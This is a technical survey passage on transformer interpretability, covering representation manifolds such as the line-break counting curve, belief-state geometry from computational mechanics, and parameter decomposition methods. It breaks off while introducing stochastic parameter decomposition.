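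Attractors seem to matter less here. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) reports a search for critical directions, the analogue of fixed points, in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. Of 111 candidates, 91 resembled saddles, 11 were repelling and 9 were attractors. These counts are rough because the search covered only sampled subspaces, but they suggest that activations mostly pass through without settling. Their paths can still be informative. Some researchers use the displacement from layer to layer to predict whether a model's answer is correct. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) keeps this measure but adds the activation's location at selected layers, arguing that the motion alone doesn't determine the computation.

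Fixed-point analysis carries over better to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tracked four such models over 128 loops, mainly on mathematical word problems. In three of them, each layer's output quickly approached its own fixed point, so the activation repeated the same cycle on every loop. The attention patterns in these models also stabilized, while the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

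One reason for the difference is whether the model receives its input again on every loop. For some of these architectures, Blayney and colleagues write one loop as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Be+\mathcal{R}$$

where $e$ is the input and $\mathcal{R}$ collects the nonlinear terms. Without $\mathcal{R}$, the state converges only if the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is smaller than 1 in size. If the model doesn't receive the input again, $A$ is the identity matrix and the value is exactly 1. In a version of Llama that researchers had converted into a looped model, it was 0.48.

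These fixed points are less informative than the line attractor. In the sentiment classifier, we can read the network's current estimate of the sentiment from the position along the line. When a looped transformer converges, we know that further loops will change little, but we still have to find out what the final state means.

### Why a network would bend an encoding

A representation manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a network encodes a continuous quantity. The number helix in language models is one example. When the length of activations is limited, a curve can keep values further apart than a straight line can. Suppose a network has to store 12 values in activations no longer than 1. Neighbouring values are 0.18 apart on a line from −1 to 1 and 0.52 apart on a circle of radius 1, so they are easier to tell apart on the circle when there is noise. The limit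 on length is realistic because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations.

With 150 values, neighbours are only 0.04 apart even on a circle. The network could instead give each value its own perpendicular direction, which would put every pair 1.41 apart but require 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions is a compromise between the two.

Current work on such curves follows *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024), which reported that language models represent the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and the twelve months likewise. The paper proposed that some features are irreducibly multidimensional, but seven points on a circle don't show whether the model uses the curve or only the points.

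### How a language model finds the end of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced a longer computation on curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts their text has to predict the line breaks. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The rest of the sentence is "aluminum.", which needs ten characters including the space before it, and the model correctly predicts a line break. This prediction requires the length of the current line, the width limit and the length of the next word, but the model's input is tokens with no character counts. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model usually placed the breaks correctly by the third line.

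Gurnee and colleagues first found ten features in a sparse dictionary that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe also predicts the count almost perfectly from the activations, but that doesn't mean the model stores the count along a straight line.

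The model builds the curve with attention heads, each of which attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over more recent ones. In effect, each head estimates the number of tokens in the line, multiplies it by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more precise.

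The model stores the width limit on a similar curve, at the tokens for line breaks. To detect that a line is nearly full, it has to compare the two curves. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, do this by turning one curve against the other. A circle shows the principle. Put the count $i$ at angle $wi$ and the width $k$ at angle $wk$, and let the head rotate the count by $w\epsilon$. The dot product that determines its attention is then

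$$\cos(w(k-i-\epsilon))$$

which is largest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. A straight line doesn't allow this. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, perhaps after scaling or shifting them. Without a shift, a count of 20 in a line of 150 would give 3,000, and a count of 45 in a line of 50 would give only 2,250, although the second line is nearly full.

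A single circle gives nearby counts almost the same score. Suppose that $w$ is 1.8 degrees per character, the width is 50 and $\epsilon$ is 5. The score is 1 at a count of 45 and 0.95 at 35. Adding a second circle that turns five times as fast makes the difference much larger, with a total of 2 at 45 and 0.95 at 35. The total falls to −0.19 at 25 but rises again to 1.31 at 5. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound in the model and call it ringing. It arises when a curve with many distinguishable points has to fit into few dimensions. It does little harm because of the way the model converts scores into attention proportions. Their curve is close to a sum of a few waves, which links it to the networks for modular addition.

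A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output varies over the whole range. Later, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time.

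### Testing the curves

When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional subspace for the character count from an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break. The deletion had little effect elsewhere. They then changed the count in the example with 42 characters by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. Making this substitution within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Similar experiments on the number of remaining characters also succeeded.

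The account also suggested that the characters "@@" might upset the count in ordinary prose, because heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend instead to these characters, which mark positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" in the example without changing the line's length, the heads did attend to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They tried 180 two-character strings in all. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage were mostly code symbols or delimiters. The damage was correlated with how much a string drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

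Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. They relied on dictionary features alone to explain the choice of the next word. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication with openly available models, provides some independent support for the counting curve, as it also found features that each respond to a limited range of positions. It found, too, that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

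### One curve or many features?

Researchers disagree about whether a curve is a new unit of description or just a family of ordinary features. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent, apart from small reconstruction errors. The ten features mark out stretches of the curve, and the strengths of the two or three active ones locate a point between them. But the feature description is longer, because it describes a boundary head as a table of interactions between count features and width features rather than as a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax".

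The curve is the better description because it is shorter and led to a correct prediction. After finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted that there had to be others to give the output its curvature. But they needed the features to make this progress. An earlier attempt with only probes and interventions failed because they looked for the wrong quantities in the wrong places.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue more strongly that geometric objects should be the basic units. They write an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

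$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds in use, $m_i$ is a position on one of them, and $f_i$ maps that position to a point in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the usual sum of feature directions, so the proposal extends the usual idea of a feature.

A sparse dictionary can only add up directions, so it has to represent a curve in pieces. Take a circle of radius 1 and the four directions right, up, left and down. For a point at 45 degrees, "right" and "up" each have strength 0.71, and together they reproduce the point exactly. But increasing "right" by 0.5 moves the point off the circle rather than around it, to a distance of 1.40 from the centre. This may be one reason why changing a single dictionary feature often has unreliable effects. Different sets of directions can also represent the same circle equally well, which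 may help explain why dictionaries differ between training runs.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary's features can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch. In dilution, many partly redundant features overlap. They trained five types of dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B and typically found dilution. For calendar years, for instance, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit.

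To reassemble the pieces, they borrowed the Ising model from statistical physics, which describes magnets as many small units that influence each other. Each feature gets a value $s_i$ of 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and the probability of a pattern is

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active overall, so a large positive $J_{ij}$ means that two features tend to occur together, and a large negative one that they exclude each other, as neighbouring pieces of a shattered curve would. Groups with strong links of either sign are candidate manifolds. The method recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues consider it a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups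 less distinct.

Curves could also use up a dictionary's capacity. Training usually penalises the sum of the feature strengths. To reproduce the circle exactly, this sum has to average 1.27 with four evenly spaced directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24, so extra features keep reducing the penalty, but by less and less. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated a case where such gains shrink very slowly. A dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million distinct features, because most entries went to a single common manifold. The researchers don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divide the counting curve similarly, which suggests that the problem doesn't arise there.

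### Do the points between the days mean anything?

A fitted curve may pass through points that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues found that activations for the days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. But "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle through the corners might encode time continuously.

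*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Stating the hour moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. In a second test, the model predicted when a train leaves on a certain day. Moving the day's activation halfway along the circle to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When the text was uncertain between two days, as in "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed on one day's spoke and moved towards the centre rather than into the gap between the days.

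Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if it were switching between seven states. Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes in another 2026 study, but they intervened close to the output, where few layers remain that could pull the activation towards one of the days. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a discrete state, and that the model's scores for the names of the days contribute much of the effect.

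If they are right, seven ordinary features that share a plane describe the weekdays about as well as a continuous curve does, though the calendar order still needs an explanation. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that models can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the computation, so finding a circle doesn't show how the model calculates with days. The counting curve is a stronger case for continuity. Its values are discrete too, but neighbouring counts overlap so much that probes are typically off by about five characters, and the boundary heads act on the whole curve at once. Weekdays may be a poor test of continuity because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for future work.

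## Belief states: computational mechanics applied to transformers

Researchers found the curves for weekdays and character counts by examining activations, and only then asked what the shapes were for. With computational mechanics, they can instead predict the shape of a transformer's activations from the process that generates the training data, before looking inside the network. Computational mechanics is a theory of the limits of prediction, first developed for chaotic systems. It describes what any system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible.

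### Tracking a hidden state

The theory treats the data as the output of a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a set of hidden states. At each step the HMM emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer receives the tokens but never the states. Each token $x$ has a labelled transition matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entries are the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving to state $j$, given that the HMM is in state $i$:

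$$T^{(x)}_{ij}=\Pr(x,\,s_j\mid s_i)$$

A simple HMM repeats the cycle "0, 1, random bit". It has three states: $S_0$ emits 0, $S_1$ emits 1, and $S_R$ emits either with equal probability. With the states in that order, the matrices are

$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\\tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\\tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The observer's belief state $\eta$ is a probability distribution over the hidden states, written as a row of numbers. When the observer sees a token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

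$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer had assigned to the token, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the observer starts with equal belief in all three states and sees a 1. Either the HMM was in $S_1$ and moved to $S_R$ (probability 1/3), or it was in $S_R$, happened to emit a 1 and moved to $S_0$ (probability 1/6). Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 1/3 for $S_0$, 0 for $S_1$ and 2/3 for $S_R$. If the next token is also 1, the HMM can't have been in $S_0$, so it must have been in $S_R$ and is now in $S_0$. From then on, the observer always knows the state.

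Two beliefs can agree about the next token and still differ about later ones:

| Tokens seen | Belief ($S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$) | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish these three situations, and would make worse predictions one step later. To predict optimally, a recurrent network therefore has to keep the whole belief in its hidden state. The argument is weaker for a transformer because it can attend to earlier positions, so experiments have to determine whether it stores full beliefs.

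### A fractal in the residual stream

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. A belief about more states is a point in a higher-dimensional simplex. The cycle above produces only seven different beliefs, but other HMMs with three states produce infinitely many. One of these is Mess3. In one version, it stays in its current state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then has an 85% chance of emitting the letter of the state it is now in, and a 7.5% chance of emitting each of the other two letters.

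An observer who starts with equal belief in each of the three states and sees the letter A updates to the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Seeing A and then B gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while B and then A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The observer never becomes certain, because the letters are unreliable and the state keeps changing. Each letter maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller region towards one corner, and the next letter shrinks that region again. There are 59,049 possible sequences of ten letters, and as the sequences get longer, their beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller copies of itself.

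The theory predicts that a linear map can recover this fractal from the residual stream of a transformer trained on the letters. This is a demanding test because strings such as ABABCAB look nothing like a fractal. The prediction also describes a great many activations concisely, since three small matrices determine where every point should be.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter. They then fitted a linear probe from its 64-dimensional final activations to the beliefs of an ideal observer. Using the probe, they found a plane in which the activations formed the predicted fractal.

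The researchers ran several controls to check that the fractal was not an artefact of the probe. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's fit improved as the network's predictions did. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but broke its connection to the letters, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

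Mess3 can't be used to test whether the network stores more than its next prediction, because different beliefs there also give different probabilities for the next letter. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between pairs of beliefs matched distances between their representations in the network with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Distances between next-bit predictions gave an $R^2$ of only 0.31, so the network evidently stored information about bits beyond the next one.

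However, no single layer represented these beliefs well. The probe succeeded only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, which also gave the probe more dimensions. Shai and colleagues explain that a network can discard a distinction before its last layer if the next prediction doesn't depend on it. They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require the linear representation that training produces.

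### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Finding beliefs in the activations doesn't explain how the network computes them. Bayes' rule is sequential, since the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and in the first layer an attention head can copy only what depends on the token at each earlier position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating looks like under this restriction. The network starts with the belief it would have without any context and adds a separate correction for each token:

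$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid Z_s=z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$.

Take a version of Mess3 that stays in its state with probability 70%, moves to each of the others with probability 15%, and emits the correct letter with probability 60%. A single A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. At each later step this correction shrinks to 0.55 times its size, because the HMM may have moved on. After the letters AAA, the sum is

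$$0.333+0.267\,(1+0.55+0.55^2)=0.83$$

Bayes' rule gives 0.79. The sum is too high because it gives each A full weight, even though the earlier letters had already made another A more likely.

The activations of a one-layer transformer trained on this version matched the account in some detail. After attention but before the MLP, they formed a different fractal, close to the one the sum predicts. The head's attention fell by a factor of about 0.55 for each position further back, almost regardless of the letters there. The vectors it copied pointed towards the three corners of the triangle. The MLP then warped the result into the fractal of correct beliefs, but Piotrowski and colleagues don't fully explain how.

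The theory also predicted when one attention head wouldn't be enough. The shrinking factor is $1-3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. If $x$ is 0.4, the factor is −0.2, so evidence that the HMM was in state A one step ago is evidence against state A now. Attention proportions can't be negative, so a single head can't produce effects whose sign alternates with distance. When the factor is negative, transformers with one head learned an incomplete fractal and made worse predictions. With a second head, they produced the predicted pattern. One head handled odd distances and the other even distances, and they copied vectors that pointed in opposite directions.

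This is better evidence than a probe alone because it links the statistics of the data to particular parts of the network, but its scope is narrow. The predictions match less well when the letters are much more or less reliable than in this example, and the correspondence no longer holds if the first layer has many heads. It also makes little difference which letters the head attends to in Mess3, whereas in language this usually matters, as the circuits for quotation marks and variable names show.

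### Several sources and other kinds of state

A July 2025 report from Simplex, an organisation where several of these researchers work, extends the framework to in-context learning, a language model's ability to get better at a task from examples in its prompt. Training text comes from many sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and computer code, so an ideal predictor has to infer both which source the text comes from and the hidden state of that source. A few examples of a task make some sources much more probable than others, so the predictions improve without any change to the weights.

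The researchers tested this idea on tosses of 29 coins, whose probabilities of heads ranged from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose the coin is fair but the observer doesn't know which of the 29 it is. Before the first toss, the observer gives heads a probability of 1/2, and the average loss is 1 bit, the lowest possible for a fair coin. If the first toss is heads, the observer considers coins biased towards heads more likely and raises the probability of heads on the next toss to 0.66, which increases the average loss on that toss to 1.07 bits. More tosses eventually bring the loss back towards 1 bit. According to Simplex, trained transformers show the same temporary rise, and the recovery is slower when the training data include more coins. A model's behaviour on a prompt can therefore depend on training sources unrelated to the prompt.

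Simplex also reports that beliefs don't have to be ordinary probabilities. Some processes would need an HMM with infinitely many states, but a more general model can generate them with a state of only a few numbers. Those numbers don't have to be probabilities, as long as the model gives every sequence of tokens a valid probability. For example, a single quantum bit can generate the Bloch Walk. The Moon Process would need infinitely many quantum bits, but a model from a still more general theory needs only a few dimensions. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on these processes learned the small models' geometry. The networks themselves are still classical, since their activations are ordinary numbers. A researcher who looked only for triangles and other simplices would have missed this structure.

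### Splitting a belief into parts

Full beliefs quickly become too large to store. If the data come from $N$ processes with three states each, there are $3^N$ combinations of states, and a belief about them needs $3^N-1$ dimensions. A separate belief about each process needs only 2 dimensions, or $2N$ in total. No information is lost if the separate beliefs are independent of each other once the observer has seen the tokens. Formally, this holds when the matrix for each token is a tensor product of one matrix per process:

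$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\otimes T_2^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes T_N^{(x)}$$

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these representations a transformer learns. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks in parallel and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in a token showed that it had parts. A joint belief would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, down from about 100 before training. A joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions to account for the same share.

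The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Varying the output of one process at a time gave subspaces whose dimensions added up to 14, while together they spanned 12. The two numbers would have been equal if the subspaces had been exactly perpendicular. The separation was already present in the embeddings, before the first layer, so the network had learned from the statistics alone which tokens shared a part.

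In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so an observer has to consider whether each token is genuine. If the part of a token that belongs to one process looks implausible, the other parts become suspect too. The five beliefs are therefore no longer independent, and storing them separately loses information. The transformers still learned separate beliefs first, using about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. When many tokens were random, they later added dimensions and their predictions improved, but when few were, they kept the separate beliefs throughout training. This suggests that training favours separate parts even when that makes predictions less accurate, at least early on.

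These experiments offer a reason why activations might break into pieces that can be understood independently, as Olah's argument requires. But the pieces here are planes or larger subspaces, so a dictionary of single directions would still split each one into several parts.

The parts can also influence each other. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies agents modelled as small automata, where each agent's output is another's input. It proves that separate beliefs about the agents are enough for optimal prediction if the tokens record every message and the initial beliefs are independent. In one experiment, agents passed messages around a circle, as in the game of telephone. With three agents, a joint belief needs 728 dimensions, whereas separate beliefs need 24. For three to five agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variance in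 the trained networks was within one of the number predicted for separate beliefs.

### Does the network use the beliefs?

As with other probes, a good fit doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs, and much of the fit may not depend on training. In an untrained network, Ehrlich and colleagues obtained an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 for the beliefs about two agents. Training raised it to at least 0.998. Even random weights pass on information about recent tokens, and in a sequence of eight tokens that may be enough to estimate much of the belief. A good fit is therefore impressive only if it is clearly better than the fit for an untrained network.

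Ehrlich and colleagues also took the final activation for one sequence and replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence, leaving the rest unchanged. In their main experiment, this closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and that of an ideal observer with the same mixture of beliefs. Moving a belief only part of the way changed the prediction by about the right amount, which suggests that the network doesn't just store a prediction for each belief it encountered in training.

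To make these changes, they first had to fit a map from beliefs to activations. Reversing the probe would not have worked reliably, because probes sometimes picked out minor directions that varied with the beliefs but had little effect on the output. The intervention was much less successful in two other pairs of agents, and in one case it left the prediction further from the target than it had been without the change. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why. They intervened after the last layer, so the experiment tests how the network turns a belief into a prediction, but not whether earlier layers use one belief to compute the next.

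### Searching a pretrained language model

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the hidden process, so they could calculate the correct beliefs. Nobody can do this for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), a project supported by Simplex, instead searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights, without assuming what their corners represent.

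Levinson started from a sparse dictionary with 16,384 features for one layer of the model and sorted the features into groups whose directions span a space of few dimensions. For each group, Levinson trained another network to describe the activations as mixtures of a few extreme points, which would be the corners of a simplex. Levinson first tested the method on a small transformer trained on five merged processes like those described above. The method recovered all five beliefs, with $R^2$ values from 0.31 to 0.89. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates, 11 with three corners and 2 with four. Random groupings of the same features produced only 3 candidates.

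A simplex can also appear when the model isn't tracking probabilities. Each feature might cover its own region of some other quantity, as with the curves that a dictionary shatters into pieces. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both places. None of the three random groups passed. (One table caption mentions a random group that did, but the table itself and the text contradict it.)

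Levinson regards this difference as the central result, but three random groups are very few for a comparison. Five of the 16 groups passed in total. If random groups were just as likely to pass as the candidates, all three would still fail about 29% of the time. The test also compares a position, which combines several features, with single features. A group could pass because two features are more informative than one, even if the model doesn't represent probabilities over hidden states.

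Levinson also pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed accordingly. The scores for the random groups, from 0.15 to 0.36, overlapped with those of most candidates. Only one candidate both had the highest score, 0.42, and passed the prediction test. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. But the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text, and in the interior the position was no better a predictor than a single feature. This is a serious weakness, because the interior is where the model would be uncertain between states. The candidate with the best predictions had corners that nobody could label reliably. At most, these results identify a few groups of features worth studying further, and Levinson also calls the evidence preliminary.

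### Is there a hidden process behind natural text?

An HMM can describe any distribution over sequences of tokens if it may have infinitely many states, as Shai and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, so the framework applies to text in principle. But for the same reason, we learn nothing about a language model from the fact that an HMM exists for its text. The prediction about Mess3 was informative because the HMM was small and the researchers knew what it was. Different HMMs can also generate the same data. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the state of the smallest one, but nobody knows what the smallest HMM for text is.

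Board games are an intermediate case. In a game such as Othello, the position on the board determines which moves can follow, so it serves as a belief state. This may explain why researchers had already found the board position in transformers trained on game transcripts. But a simplex with one corner for every possible position would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has, so the network must compress it, and the theory doesn't yet predict which information it would discard. The basic theory also assumes optimal prediction, which large language models don't achieve.

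Keeping separate beliefs about separate parts would be a natural way to compress a very large belief, and Shai and colleagues (2026) argue that large models are under strong pressure to do this. However, Ehrlich and colleagues show that separation can fail when the data leaves out some of the messages between the parts. In one of their examples, a belief based on all the messages needs 8 dimensions, while a belief based on only one agent's messages needs about 22. Transformers trained on the incomplete data also used more dimensions. Text leaves out much of what the people it describes think and do, so its hidden causes may not separate as neatly as those in the experiments.

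Even a successful separation would not identify the true parts. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two interacting agents, whether or not two agents produced it, and they leave open which description a transformer tends to use. Researchers applying the theory to a language model know to look for beliefs, but they still have to work out what the beliefs are about. Levinson suggests building text collections in which the relevant hidden states are known and can be checked.

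## Starting from the weights: parameter decomposition and singular learning theory

Belief states, curves and sparse dictionaries all describe activations, which are the results of a computation. As the interpretability company Goodfire points out, reading activations doesn't immediately explain the computation. For example, if the two-neuron network for $|a-b|$ had output weights of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 1, it would compute $a-b$, but each input would still produce the same hidden activations. An account of what the two neurons represent would fit both networks, so distinguishing them requires looking at the weights.

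The units in a dictionary can also reflect the dictionary method rather than the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that applies a single linear map to every input. A dictionary for this layer can keep getting sparser as broad entries are replaced with narrower ones, even though the layer always performs the same simple computation. Researchers call this feature splitting. Dictionaries also don't explain why some entries resemble each other. In one dictionary, the entry for Einstein pointed in a similar direction to entries about physics, German topics and famous people. Braun and colleagues suspect that the network applies the same physics-related operations along all the physics directions, in which case the operations would be the better unit.

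Since weights don't vary with the input, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats them as the natural units for describing a whole network. But superposition makes single weights hard to read. Parameter decomposition instead treats all the network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes this vector as a sum:

$$\theta=P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C$$

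Each parameter component $P_c$ has an entry for every weight, so it can span several neurons, attention heads or layers. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in small adjustments to many neurons. Together, those adjustments form one direction in the space of weights. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output on inputs that involve the fact. On other inputs, we can ablate the component (remove it from the sum) without changing the output.

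### The shortest description of a computation

There are infinitely many ways to split a vector into a sum, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Braun and colleagues take theirs from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest. Here the data are the computations that the network carries out on its training inputs. To describe one of these computations, we have to say which of the $C$ components it uses and what each of them contains:

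$$\text{length}(x)\approx\sum_{c\ \text{used on}\ x}\big(\log_2 C+\text{length}(P_c)\big)$$

A weight matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers. If we treat the whole matrix as one component, describing what it computes on any input takes all of these numbers. If we treat every weight as its own component, each component is very short to describe, but most inputs use nearly all of them. If we instead use 1,000 rank-one components, an input might use only 20. Each rank-one component is the product of one column and one row, so it takes 1,536 numbers to describe. The 20 components together take 30,720 numbers, about a nineteenth of the number in the full matrix, plus about 200 bits to identify which components the input uses.

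A good decomposition therefore uses few components per input (minimality), and each component is simple (simplicity). Braun and colleagues also require the components to sum to the original weights (faithfulness). Otherwise, the short description might describe a different network that produces the same outputs.

The principle allows more than one formula. The one above counts a component's length again for every input that uses it. A code that described each component only once would put more weight on the total number of components, and might therefore select a different decomposition.

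The triangle network that stores three features in two dimensions has a decomposition that meets all three criteria:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0\\0&0.87&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-0.5\\0&0&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

When only the first feature is present, the network needs only the first component. We can remove or scale down the other two in any combination and the output is still (1, 0, 0), because they contribute only negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find this solution because it returns at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

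### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), finds the components by gradient descent. One loss measures the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. To find out which components an input uses, APD calculates an attribution for each:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

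Here $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_o$ measures how much that output would change with a small change in each weight. The dot product estimates how much the output would change if the component were removed. APD then sums only the $k$ components with the largest attributions, runs the network with the resulting weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. A third loss penalises components of high rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Gradient descent can't minimise a count directly, so APD penalises a fractional power of each singular value instead.

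Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks small enough that they had an idea of the right answer. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of the weight matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is perfect), but were about 11% too short. A harder test used a network that computes $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so it has to spread each function over several neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second one. This problem was worse when the neurons were divided between two layers.

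APD was impractical for anything larger. Every component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers. APD found the right components only for a narrow range of settings, and nobody knows the most important one, $k$, in advance for a real network. The attributions can also be wrong. When an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the output, but removing a component might change it a lot.

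### Random masks instead of attributions

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both the attributions and the fixed $k$. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{T}$$

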